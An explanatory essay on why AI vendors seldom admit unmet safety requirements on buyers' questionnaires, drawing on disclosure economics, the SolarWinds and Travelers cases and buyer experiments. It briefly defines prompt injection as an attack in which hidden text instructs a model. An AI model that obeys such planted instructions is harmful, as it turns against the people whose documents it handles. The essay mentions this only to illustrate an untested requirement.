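# Why AI vendors rarely admit unmet safety requirements, and what makes candour pay

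## What a vendor attestation is and when admitting a gap pays

Before buying an AI system, a hospital, bank or government department will often send the seller a list of requirements covering how the system stores data, who tested it and for what, and what happens when it fails. The seller answers in writing, and the buyer uses the answers to help decide who gets the contract. Regulators and the public receive similar statements in other forms. Sellers seldom admit in these statements that a requirement is unmet. Incentives largely explain why they don't, and when admitting it would serve them better. Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1980s, using examples such as apples and diamonds.

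An attestation is a vendor's formal statement that it or its product meets a stated requirement. Standards bodies define the term a little more strictly. The *attestation* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary, which follows an international standard, describes a statement that "fulfillment of specified requirements has been demonstrated", so someone must demonstrate compliance before anyone signs. Many vendors make their statements without that demonstration, and the term includes those statements here. Electropedia's *attestation* entry (2013), part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, adds that the assurance carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own. It also distinguishes first-party attestation, where a supplier vouches for itself, from third-party attestation, where an outside body vouches for it. A vendor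 that fills in a buyer's form is making a first-party attestation.

Larkfield, an invented company, sells an AI system that drafts replies to patients' letters. A hospital group sends it 50 requirements, and Larkfield meets 47 of them. It keeps logs of the system's output for 90 days, but the hospitals want a year. It has tested an old version of the system, but not the current one, against prompt injection, an attack in which text hidden in a document gives the model instructions. It requires a second login step for customers but not for its own support staff, who can open the same letters. Each of these is a gap, which is a requirement the vendor does not meet, or meets only in part, when it makes the statement.

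If Larkfield answers "yes" 50 times, it makes an all-green claim. If it names at least one gap that the hospitals could not easily have found themselves, it makes a candid disclosure. Admitting something that is already on the company's public website carries little risk and tells the reader nothing. Larkfield can attach a remediation plan, a dated commitment to close the gaps it has disclosed. US agencies call this a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), which NIST's *plan of action and milestones* entry describes as a document listing the tasks, the resources they need, the milestones and the scheduled completion dates. The dates matter most, because once 1 March has passed, the hospitals can ask whether the year of log storage exists.

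### Four ways to reach 50 out of 50

Suppose a vendor reports on the form that it meets every requirement. If the hospitals ever find out that it doesn't, they will probably call the answer a lie. They may be right, because the employee who filled in the form may have known that the logs last 90 days and typed "yes" beside "12 months" anyway.

Larkfield can turn the prompt-injection answer green without anyone writing something they know to be false. The form asks whether the vendor tests the system against such attacks. Larkfield tested a version of it eighteen months ago, so it can answer "yes" on a generous reading of the question. It can also turn the login answer green by taking "the system" to mean only the product that customers see. That definition excludes the support tool, and the answer is true of the product that remains.

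A vendor may also give a false answer out of ignorance. In the spring, an engineer cut log storage from a year to 90 days to save money and told nobody in sales. The employee filling in the form copies last year's answer, so the hospitals receive the same false statement that a lying vendor would have sent.

The four look identical to the buyer, but they call for different remedies. A heavier penalty gives a liar a reason to stop. It does less about a generous reading, because the vendor will argue, perhaps successfully, that the answer was true. A more specific question works better there, such as "On what date did you last test the version you are selling us?" A form that lists the systems it covers leaves less room to narrow the scope. Penalties don't reduce ignorance unless they prompt the vendor to check, and a rule that punishes only knowing falsehoods could backfire, since a vendor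 can avoid knowing by never checking. Real answers probably mix these. A sales team that half suspects the logs have changed but doesn't ask because it has a deadline is somewhere between ignorant and lying.

### Unraveling

A well-known economic argument, called unraveling, holds that sellers should not be able to hide poor quality by staying silent. Suppose quality in a market is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each seller knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay what they expect to get. If nobody discloses, buyers value every product at the average, 50. A seller at 80 would then lose 30 by staying silent, so it discloses, as does every other seller above 50. The remaining silent sellers average 25, so those between 25 and 50 now have a reason to disclose. The silent average then falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and by the tenth step to less than 0.1. In the end, only a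 seller at 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

The rounds illustrate the logic and don't have to take place. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) reaches the same result in one step, using a box of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. A label that promises "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. By the same reasoning, a box with no label holds no apples. Grossman chose the conditions that should most favour concealment, with a single seller and customers who have never bought from it before and never will again. Even then, the seller gains nothing by being vague, because customers can work out what it has by asking which seller would benefit from saying only that much.

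Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. He may report, conceal or blur them, but he may not report falsely, either because a demonstration would expose him or because the law forbids it. Since he can always show everything, he will never send a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full data would. A buyer who reasons correctly won't estimate too high on average either, so the estimate must match the full data every time. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". A buyer told that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard suspects that it does not exceed it by much.

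A 50-item form seems an ideal setting for this theory. Grossman notes in a footnote that where only a few specific facts matter, the buyer can ask for them, and that disclosure laws seem to help mainly where the buyer has no idea what to ask, as with the countless possible defects of a house. The hospitals know what to ask and have listed it on the form. Under the theory, then, Larkfield would prove its 47 items and be marked down for the rest, and every other vendor would do the same. Sellers in general do not behave this way, and economists have long wanted to know why. In their research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), Dranove and Jin put the failure of unraveling first among the theoretical issues they discuss.

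### What stops it

First, proof costs money. Robert Verrecchia added this cost to the model in 1983, for a manager deciding whether to release information that will move the firm's share price. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a set of lecture slides on Verrecchia's paper, explains that the manager discloses news above a threshold and withholds news below it, and that the cost of disclosure creates the threshold. Suppose proof costs 10 on the scale from 0 to 100. A seller at 20 who discloses nets 10. If everyone below 20 stays silent, buyers value a silent seller at that group's average, which is also 10. The unraveling therefore stops at 20, and the buyer can't tell the worst sellers from those whose news was decent but not worth the expense of proving. For an AI vendor, the cost might be an outside tester's fee, or the help an attacker would get from a detailed account of the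 vendor's defences.

Buyers may also doubt whether the seller has any evidence to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price without harming the business. One answer economists took from the paper is that investors cannot be sure the manager knows anything. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains the point using a test. If the test always gives a clear result, a silent seller must have failed it. If it is sometimes inconclusive, a seller with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one with no result. This can keep many sellers silent. Suppose three sellers in four know their quality and the fourth does not. Informed sellers below 33 then stay silent. They make up a quarter of the market and average about 17, while the uninformed make up another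 quarter and average 50. Together, the two groups average 33, which is exactly what a seller at the threshold could get by disclosing.

That matters a good deal for AI, where a vendor can often plausibly say that nobody has run a given test. If buyers judge "we have not tested this" less harshly than "we tested this and it failed", a vendor has a reason not to run the test.

The argument also requires readers to infer the worst from silence, and real readers may be more charitable. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, note that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, and to question one another's statements less too. Even a few trusting readers can change the outcome. If one buyer in five values a silent product at 50 while the other four reason correctly, sellers below about 17 do better by keeping quiet. Laboratory experiments can test whether real readers infer the worst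 from silence.

Milgrom also considers a suspicious buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports only the most favourable ones, and the buyer, knowing this, assumes that each missing fact is no better than the worst one shown. If a procurement officer had time to read only ten of Larkfield's 50 answers closely, and Larkfield picked the ten, the officer would read about ten of its strengths. The officer would learn that the other 40 answers are no stronger, but not which three fail.

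### A bare "yes" is cheap talk

All the obstacles so far assume that the seller tells the truth when it speaks, but most questionnaires do not meet that assumption. Grossman allows only claims that anyone can check for free after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond, and excludes claims too vague to check, such as a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world. Milgrom's salesman can stay silent but cannot misreport. Both describe verifiable disclosure, a statement backed by evidence that the reader can check and the seller cannot fake.

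Typing "yes" in a spreadsheet cell takes no evidence and almost no effort, and the hospitals cannot check the answer when they read it. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, and the unraveling theorem does not cover it. In the apple market, the seller of a half-empty box has to choose between an honest label and no label, but in a questionnaire the same seller can write "100". Hospitals would still be suspicious of a blank cell, so no vendor leaves one, and a vendor that wants to hide a gap has to write something false.

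Cheap talk can still carry information, and Farrell and Rabin show when, using an imaginary firm called Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job that suits able people and an undemanding one that suits the less able. Sally, a job candidate, knows her own ability. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, so Farrell and Rabin conclude that Rayco can take her word. But if the demanding job pays enough that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing. A vendor that wants the contract regardless of how long it keeps its logs is in the same position. When a speaker wants to exaggerate only a little, rough statements can still be informative. A vendor that would have to pay for a failed installation has some reason to limit its exaggeration, so its "yes" deserves a little more weight.

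Hospitals can believe a bare "no" without any evidence, because a vendor that meets the log requirement has no reason to deny it. It is harder for them to decide how to treat the vendor's other 47 answers. A vendor that admitted three gaps might also have admitted a fourth, which would make its "yes" more credible than a rival's. Or it might have admitted three small gaps to draw attention away from a large one. The models do not establish which explanation a buyer will believe, and the commercial value of candour depends heavily on it.

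Most false attestations carry some risk of later punishment under a contract or statute. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) studies the cases between lying without consequence and being unable to lie at all. A sender has a type, a number from 0 to 1, and wants the receiver to believe it is higher. A sender who claims type t′ when the truth is t loses k·C(t′, t). In the basic case, C is lowest at the truth and rises ever more steeply as the lie grows, and k scales the overall loss. One source of such a loss is a random check with a penalty, as in a tax audit.

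In the equilibria that Kartik examines, almost every sender inflates. Receivers expect this and discount the claims, so on the whole nobody is fooled. No sender stops inflating, because a truthful claim would be discounted too and make its sender look worse than it is. Inflated claims are also limited by the top of the scale, so senders with high types cluster on the highest messages, while those with low types still reveal their types through their claims. Claims move closer to the truth as k rises, and inflation is extreme when k is near zero.

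This seems a fair description of a stack of all-green forms. Larkfield, at 47, is near the top of the scale, where vendors with 46, 48 and 50 may all send in 50 yeses. If the hospitals have learned to read "50" as "somewhere in the high forties", they may read an honest 47 as something like 44. They would then mark Larkfield down twice for its candour, once for the three gaps it admits and once for exaggeration they wrongly assume.

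Grossman proposed that sellers guarantee the outcome when nobody can check their claims. A lawyer who cannot prove skill can offer to charge $1,000 for a lost case and $10,000 for a won one. Larkfield could likewise promise to pay the hospitals a fixed sum if patients' letters leak. Grossman was surprised that sellers do not offer more such guarantees, and observed that a householder can buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sells the burglar alarm. If a vendor offers no such guarantee, a penalty for false answers has to give buyers some of the same assurance.

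### The vendor's choice as a formula

To work out how large the penalty must be for candour to pay, let M be the contract's value to the vendor. Let w1 be the chance of winning it by claiming to meet every requirement, and w0 the chance of winning it by admitting a gap. Let p be the chance that someone catches a false answer after the vendor has won, and F the resulting penalty, including fines, damages and lost later business. Let L be the legal cost of the admission, for instance because an opponent's lawyer can quote it in court.

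With the all-green answer the vendor can expect w1·(M − p·F). With the candid answer it can expect w0·M − L. Candour pays when the candid figure is the larger, which rearranges to

w1·p·F > (w1 − w0)·M + L

The left side is the expected penalty for a false answer, and the right side is the business a vendor loses and the legal trouble it faces by answering honestly.

Some invented numbers for Larkfield: M is $1 million, w1 is 0.60, w0 is 0.45 and L is zero. Candour then costs 0.15 × $1 million, or $150,000, in expected business. If the hospitals rarely look, so that p is 0.05, the left side is 0.60 × 0.05 × F, or 0.03·F, and the penalty must exceed $5 million before honesty pays. If they catch half of all false answers, p is 0.5 and a penalty above $500,000 is enough. The threshold also moves with the other quantities:

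| Chance of winning when candid (w0) | Legal cost of admitting (L) | Penalty needed at p = 0.05 | Penalty needed at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | $0 | over $5 million | over $500,000 |
| 0.45 | $100,000 | over $8.3 million | over $833,000 |
| 0.55 | $0 | over $1.7 million | over $167,000 |
| 0.60 | $0 | any penalty | any penalty |

For small vendors, more frequent checks are likely to work better than harsher punishments, even though in theory only the product of p and F matters. A start-up that faces a $5 million penalty over a $1 million contract may go bankrupt, and the part of the penalty it could never pay does not deter it. The most common sanction is perhaps the loss of the contract itself. If that makes F equal to M, candour pays only when p is above 0.25, so buyers would have to catch more than one in four false answers.

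The formula assumes a single decision-maker who knows about the gap, so it best fits a vendor that lies. A vendor that reads the requirement generously or narrows its scope faces a smaller p·F, because it can defend its answer even after someone finds the gap. A vendor that doesn't know about the gap isn't making this choice. In larger companies, the salesperson who fills in the form may collect a commission this year, while the company pays the penalty three years later. Larkfield could also close the gap before it answers, an option the inequality leaves out. For the logs, that may only mean buying more storage.

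Each of the later cases changes one of these quantities. An outside audit raises p, and a fraud statute raises F. A safe harbour can lower L. It is a legal rule that reduces or removes penalties for a firm that meets set conditions, such as reporting its own violation. Buyers who take an admission as a sign of credibility raise w0. If they raise it above w1 and L is small, the right-hand side turns negative, and the vendor does better by admitting its gaps even if nobody checks.

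## Security and AI questionnaires sent to suppliers

Larkfield's form has 50 questions, which is an ordinary length. RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* (2020) surveyed people who vet vendors for their employers. About 70% sent questionnaires of 11 to 100 questions, and nearly one in five sent longer ones. Questionnaires were also the most common way of vetting a vendor. Of the respondents' programmes, 84% used them and 12% used nothing else.

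### From dispatch to sign-off

The process usually starts when a department finds a product it wants. The hospitals' outpatient managers, for example, might want Larkfield's system by the autumn. A risk analyst at the hospital group sends the questionnaire to Larkfield's salesperson, who passes it to someone who knows the systems, often a security engineer. Lawyers may edit the answers. The analyst then asks about anything that looks wrong, and a manager at the group accepts the remaining risk or turns the product down. In the Ponemon Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments* (2026), 60% of respondents said a single assessment can take four months or more.

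Many buyers write their own forms, but standard ones exist. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire, which covers how a cloud service implements each of the Alliance's security measures, or controls. A vendor can fill it in once and show it to every customer. The Alliance's AI version, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.0.2* (2025), pairs each control with a question, such as "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" It also sorts the material by stage of the AI system's life and by type of asset, such as data or models. Coalfire, a firm that sells audits, counts 243 controls in the underlying list. The form has a section where the vendor justifies its answers and supplies evidence, which the buyer can check if the vendor fills it in properly.

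In the current cloud version, the main answer column takes "yes", "no" or "not applicable". A vendor that partly meets a requirement has to pick one and explain in the notes. The buyer decides how much each answer is worth. Suppose the hospitals award one point for "yes" and half a point for "partly". All three of Larkfield's gaps are partial, so it would score 48.5 out of 50 and lose 3% of the marks by answering honestly.

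Other buyers don't award points. *Security Questionnaires Aren't Making Anyone Safer* (2025), an essay for risk analysts, describes buyers who filter the spreadsheet for "no" and treat each one as a finding that the vendor must fix. Larkfield would then face three rounds of calls, while a rival with 50 yeses would face none. Some buyers word a few questions negatively, so that "no" is the right answer, presumably to catch vendors who answer "yes" to everything.

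A "no" seldom ends the sale by itself. *Answering "Dumb Security Questionnaires"* (ramimac.me, 2024), a practitioner's guide for vendors, says that only a tiny subset of questions are dealbreakers, and that in larger companies the person reading the answers is unlikely to have the power to block a purchase. If so, the gap between the chance of winning with a clean form (w1) and with a candid one (w0) may be small for most items. Delay is often the bigger problem, and the formula leaves it out.

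The Alliance also runs a public registry of completed assessments. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains that a vendor at Level 1 submits its own answers without an outside audit, while Level 2 requires an independent assessment. The Alliance's *STAR for AI* page puts the total at over 3,400 assessments, but the listings don't readily show how often vendors answer "no". The Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Scytale AI* (2021), for example, shows when the company joined, when it last updated its entry and which version of the form it used. To get a rate, a researcher would have to open the questionnaires and count. The count would cover only vendors that chose to publish, and they may admit more in private, where competitors and attackers can't read their answers.

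### Who wants a "yes"

Larkfield's salesperson wants the contract signed this quarter, and a "no" could delay it. The security engineer knows about the gaps but has many other forms to complete. Lee (2025), in *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk*, says each questionnaire takes 5 to 15 hours and larger companies receive hundreds a month. Lee was writing for Vanta, which sells a way to avoid these questionnaires. Every "no" requires an explanation and probably a meeting. The engineer may not control the final answers. In Forrester's *The Third-Party Risk Questionnaire Equation Doesn't Add Up*, a former security chief recalls that sales, procurement or legal staff sometimes controlled the response and mainly wanted it finished.

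The advice on ramimac.me shows how a conscientious person ends up reading a question generously. The guide insists on good faith and tells vendors that they may sometimes say no, but also to "find a way to 'yes'" from some perspective on the question and clarify later if the customer digs. A vendor asked whether it has deadlines for fixing serious flaws can answer "yes" without saying what they are. It can also answer "no" but add that the company is "exploring" the measure. That sounds like a remediation plan, but it has no date, and the guide points out that it isn't binding unless it is written into the contract.

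The buyer's risk analyst has some reason to find problems, since finding them justifies the job, but is short of time. The median team in the RiskRecon and Cyentia Institute survey had two people, and the typical programme assessed 50 vendors a year per staff member. After a breach, an analyst who approved a vendor despite a "no" may also have to defend that decision, while one who relied on a false "yes" can cite the vendor's answer.

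The outpatient managers mostly want the product. According to *Security Questionnaires Aren't Making Anyone Safer*, business units hide vendors from the risk team until the last minute to avoid delay. By then, neither the business unit nor the vendor wants a "no".

Still, a perfect form can backfire. One practitioner, writing in the ramimac.me guide, admits to getting suspicious when every answer on a questionnaire is "yes". Experiments on buyers are a better test of how common that reaction is.

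### How far buyers trust the answers

The most quoted figures come from the RiskRecon and Cyentia Institute survey of 154 risk professionals. Only 34% said they believed vendors' answers, and 14% were highly confident that vendors met the requirements. Yet 81% of programmes reported that at least three-quarters of their vendors passed with no exceptions. Taken at face value, these figures mean that many buyers approved questionnaires they did not believe.

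RiskRecon sells security ratings, which compete with questionnaires. Many of the respondents had attended workshops where its experts spoke, and about two-thirds worked in finance. The 81% is also ambiguous, because the text presents it as vendors claiming perfect compliance, but the chart beside it labels it as programmes that rarely require remediation. If the chart is right, some vendors may have admitted gaps and been approved anyway, which would be a much better sign for candour.

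Later retellings overstated the disbelief. Security Magazine cited research by the same two organisations as finding that 85% of professionals don't believe the answers, and the blurb for RiskRecon's 2021 conference talk, *Why You Can't Trust Vendor Questionnaires*, gave 81%. If 34% believe the answers, at most 66% do not. The talk's 81% may be the pass rate, misreported as the share who don't believe the answers.

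The Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,465 IT and security practitioners for ProcessUnity, which sells assessment software. On average, they said 43% of vendors' responses needed follow-up or remediation, and 27% of vendors never replied. These figures suggest that many vendors don't pass cleanly, though "follow-up" could include chasing an incomplete form. Only 16% of respondents said that at least 90% of the vendors needing remediation had completed it. Buyers with that experience have good reason to doubt a promise to fix something later.

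Reported trust also varies with the wording of the question. ITPro's *95% of organizations don't fully trust their cybersecurity vendors* reports a survey by Sophos, itself a security vendor. A cautious buyer might not fully trust even an honest supplier. In KPMG's *Global TPRM Survey 2026* (2026), most organisations were confident in their risk data, though few rated it very high quality.

These surveys collected opinions and did not check vendors' answers against their systems, so they can't show how many "yes" answers are false. At most, they suggest that many risk staff discount what they read, as the receivers in Kartik's model do. They don't show how those staff treat a vendor that volunteers a "no".

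### Language models on both sides

By 2024, the ramimac.me guide was already complaining that language models wrote the questionnaires, answered them and assessed the responses. Answering software typically drafts replies from the vendor's policies and past answers, which saves hours of dull work but can also spread a mistake. Larkfield's library of approved answers would still contain the promise of a year of logs, and the software would repeat it to every customer who asked, perhaps with no employee involved who might notice. Software that read the storage settings directly would give a more accurate answer.

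Buyers use these tools too. In the Ponemon Institute survey, 44% had fully or partly adopted AI for vetting vendors. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance and Whistic partner to advance secure, responsible AI development* reports that the Alliance offered its members a trial of one product, which checks a vendor's security documents against the standard questionnaire. Such a tool could raise p, the chance of catching a false answer, when a "yes" contradicts the vendor's own policy, but not when the vendor has a policy that nobody follows.

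The Alliance has also automated the grading. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* (2025) announced Valid-AI-ted, which uses a language model to grade Level 1 self-assessments. The Alliance now also offers it for the AI questionnaire. SecurityBrief UK reports that the tool scores every question and sends the results privately to the vendor, which can revise its answers and resubmit. Vendors outside the Alliance get up to ten resubmissions. Those that reach the required standard receive a badge for the public registry.

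The badge doesn't show buyers how many attempts the vendor took to earn it. A vendor can raise its grade by improving its security or just by describing it better, and without an outside audit, buyers may find it hard to tell which the vendor did.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells software that companies and governments use to manage their computer networks. In October 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) quotes internal documents at length and gives a rare look at how a vendor thinks about questionnaires. The case never reached trial, so the claims that follow are allegations.

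SolarWinds noted in an internal presentation from August 2017 that commercial customers asked about security in their questionnaires, and warned, "Without appropriate answers we will lose business." It had already lost one renewal because it used free code-scanning tools that missed some flaws. Managers evidently believed that w0 was well below w1.

Late that year, SolarWinds posted a Security Statement on its website and began using it to answer customers' questionnaires. An employee who saw a draft called it "aspirational". According to the statement, the company's development process included penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In December, Brown sent a supervisor a colour-coded progress report. It marked answering customers' security questions green, because the statement was now public, and penetration testing red, with a note that there was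 none of external properties or internal security.

In January 2018, an engineering manager told senior colleagues that "we don't do some of the things that are indicated" in the section on secure development, and said that teams would start adopting the practices that year. SolarWinds therefore had something like a remediation plan, but customers saw only the claim of full compliance. In 2019, a customer asked about security testing before completing a purchase, and Brown told colleagues that the reply had described partly mitigated problems as "mitigated". The testers had rated one of these problems critical, though another employee apparently considered it a non-issue.

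SolarWinds' internal scores were poor. In October 2018, it rated itself from 0 to 5 on about 300 items using the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which its Security Statement said it followed. More than 25 items scored 0 and more than 50 scored 1. A 2019 review against a more detailed NIST catalogue found a practice in place for 21 of 325 controls and none for 198, while the other 106 needed closer review. SolarWinds replied in *Setting the Record Straight on the SEC and SUNBURST* that the 2019 review was preliminary, covered a small subset of products and used an entirely different standard from the framework it claimed to follow. This objection is reasonable for the 2019 numbers but applies less to the 2018 scores, although a company can arguably "follow" a self-assessment framework and still score badly.

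In January 2019, attackers entered SolarWinds' systems through a remote-access weakness that an engineer had flagged the previous June. They later hid malicious code in the company's main product, which it delivered to more than 18,000 customers. SolarWinds' shares fell more than 16% on the day it disclosed the attack in December 2020, and about 35% by the end of the month.

In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, including the claims about press releases and blog posts, which he considered too vague to mislead investors. He let the fraud claim over the company's Security Statement proceed because the SEC had plausibly alleged that it contained false statements about access controls and passwords. A vendor's lawyer could conclude that the specific claims most useful to a buyer are also the most likely to end up in court.

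A year later, the two sides told the court they had reached a settlement in principle. Instead, on 20 November 2025, the SEC dropped the case for good. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) described the dismissal as an exercise of discretion that did not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the filing does not explain what may have changed.

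The case gives other vendors little reason to fear F, the penalty for a false answer. The SEC spent two years in court and won no fine. It could sue because SolarWinds had public shareholders, which many AI start-ups don't have. The statement also stayed online for about three years before the attack drew attention to it, so p does not look high either.

### A false "yes" on an insurance form

Insurers can impose a more direct penalty. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in March 2022. Its president signed a separate form attesting that the company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The policy began on 4 April, and the company suffered a ransomware attack in May.

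Travelers investigated and went to court in July, arguing that it would not have issued the policy had it known the truth (Insurance Journal, *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use*, 2022). According to Browne Jacobson's *Multifactor authentication*, Travelers had found that ICS used multifactor authentication only for its firewall, and not for its server or other systems. The "yes" was partly true, like Larkfield's answer about logins. In August, the two sides agreed to cancel the policy from its inception, leaving no cover for any past, present or future claim (Insurance Journal, 2022). Reed Smith (2022) put the policy's value at $1 million. Because the parties settled, the court never ruled on whether the answer was false.

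Rescission mainly raises F. A company that lies to get insurance and loses the cover when it needs to claim has paid premiums for very little. If applicants expected this, few would knowingly lie, but the threat of rescission would do less to prevent honest mistakes and generous readings of the questions.

The effect on p is smaller, because insurers tend to check answers only after a loss. An insurer facing a $1 million claim has a strong reason to reread the application, and Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* describes that pattern in its title. Before a claim, checking costs money and may drive away a customer. If one policyholder in 25 suffers an attack each year, and the insurer then exposes every false answer among them, the chance that a given false answer is exposed that year, p, is only 0.04.

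To raise p much further, insurers would have to verify attestations before selling policies. Forrester's *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations?* argues that failing to do so is costly for both parties. In *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations*, Lawton (2022) thought the ICS case could change how underwriters evaluate such claims, but he was writing a month after the settlement, too early to know whether it did.

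### What a written answer is good for

The best defence of questionnaires is that a vendor's written "yes", though easy to give without proof, can later become evidence. Both disputes illustrate this. The part of the SEC's case that survived the 2024 ruling concerned a published document, and Travelers had a signed form on the exact subject in dispute. A salesperson's spoken assurances would have been much harder to use. A specific question may also lead an honest vendor to check something for the first time.

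Questionnaire answers bind a vendor more strongly when the buyer puts them in the contract. A vendor can warrant that its answers are true, and under a typical warranty the buyer does not have to prove that the vendor knew an answer was false. Vendors can therefore be liable for honest mistakes as well as lies, which gives them a reason to check their answers before signing. The ramimac.me guide says that Dropbox once explored moving questionnaire items directly into contracts, but that this isn't widespread beyond a few key terms. Vendors often cap the damages they will pay, and many contracts state that the signed agreement replaces everything the parties said earlier, which can exclude the questionnaire unless the buyer attaches it to the contract.

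An attached form also changes the consequences of answering "no". If Larkfield warrants all 50 answers, it is in breach over three of them from the first day. If it instead warrants 47 and lists the other three as exceptions, the hospitals can't sue it under that warranty for the gaps it listed. Company takeovers commonly work the same way. The seller warrants a long list of facts, and its lawyers look for exceptions to disclose because each one reduces what the seller might have to pay.

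## Experiments on how buyers respond to disclosed flaws

A vendor that lists the safety requirements it doesn't meet has to win the contract from a buyer who knows about them. How much this hurts its chances depends on how people react to sellers who disclose a flaw and to sellers who disclose nothing. Economists and marketing researchers have run experiments on both, though mostly with students and paid online participants rather than procurement staff.

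### How people read silence

Unraveling is the argument that silence reveals poor quality, and it depends on readers assuming the worst when nothing is disclosed. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this in a simple game. A sender held private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence.

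The players also stated what they expected of each other. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they thought receivers would act, and on average they were right. Withholding was therefore a fairly sensible response to trusting receivers. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5 and receivers treat silence as a 2. A sender with a 1 gains a point by hiding it, a sender with a 2 loses nothing, and senders with a 3 or higher do better by disclosing. If 1s and 2s are equally common and all of them stay silent, their average quality is 1.5, so receivers overrate them by half a point on average.

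Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Most buyers of AI systems probably don't get it either. A hospital group that accepts a vague answer about prompt injection may never learn what the vendor concealed, and it won't buy another such system for years. Buyers therefore probably trust vague answers more than they should. The game is less informative about plain "yes" or "no" answers, because its senders could only disclose or withhold, while a vendor filling in a form can also lie.

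### A simulated market for AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) recruited 330 people online for a small "market for lemons", the economists' name for a market where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Each participant made 30 decisions, ten on each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned £2.50 for taking part and 10p for each correct answer, about £4.40 in total for 25 minutes.

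The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%. Depending on the condition, three, six or nine of the ten were bad, and nobody told participants how many. After each decision, participants learned whether the answer was correct and got a new pool of systems, so they couldn't find one good system and stick with it.

In the no-disclosure conditions, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw each system's accuracy score. Two-thirds of the bad systems scored about 65%, so participants could tell they were bad. The other third scored about 90%, like the good ones, because their defect was poor training data, which the score did not reflect. These six conditions had 50 people each. A benchmark group of 30 faced nine bad systems but saw both accuracy and data quality, so they could always identify the good one.

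The middle two columns of this table follow from the design, and the last gives the measured effect of showing people the scores.

| Bad systems in the pool | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a high-scoring system is right | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 67.5% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 22.5% | 34% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

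Participants delegated about as many decisions with scores as without them, whether three, six or nine systems were bad. With six bad systems, the scores should have led more people to delegate. Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to get about 55% right, which would make delegating worse than working alone without scores but better with them. The scores did affect which system participants picked. The odds of choosing a bad one fell by about 91% when three were bad, 60% when six were and 55% when nine were.

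Participants without scores learned slowly, even with feedback after every decision. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. So feedback doesn't reliably correct misplaced trust, at least when it arrives one purchase at a time.

The strangest result came from the benchmark group, who delegated only about 58% of their decisions even though they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. They still got about three more answers right in every ten than people who faced the same pool with no information, but roughly five fewer out of 30 than if they had delegated every decision. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons, but did not test which applied. Even perfect proof of quality may therefore not win a vendor the sale, since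 the hospitals could believe everything Larkfield tells them and still have their own staff write the letters.

The researchers imposed these labels, so participants had no reason to read a poor score as a sign of a seller's honesty, and the experiment does not test how buyers respond to a vendor's own admission. It does show that most people avoid a product with a visibly bad score when nine alternatives are on the same screen. Here they were right to avoid it, because a score of 65% always belonged to a system that was wrong 85% of the time.

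The high scores may be more relevant to an all-green form. When nine systems in ten were bad, a system with a high score still had a 75% chance of being bad, because so many bad systems could get that score. If nearly every vendor returns 50 yeses, buyers should put similarly little weight on them. That would lower w1, the chance of winning with a clean form, so a vendor would give up less by being candid.

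### Sellers who mention a drawback

Marketing researchers have studied voluntary admissions for decades as "two-sided messages", which give a product's drawbacks along with its strengths. The idea goes back to US Army research during the Second World War, which found that one-sided messages worked better on people who already agreed and two-sided messages on people who didn't. In a hospital group, the first audience might be the outpatient managers who want the product, and the second the risk analyst who doubts the form.

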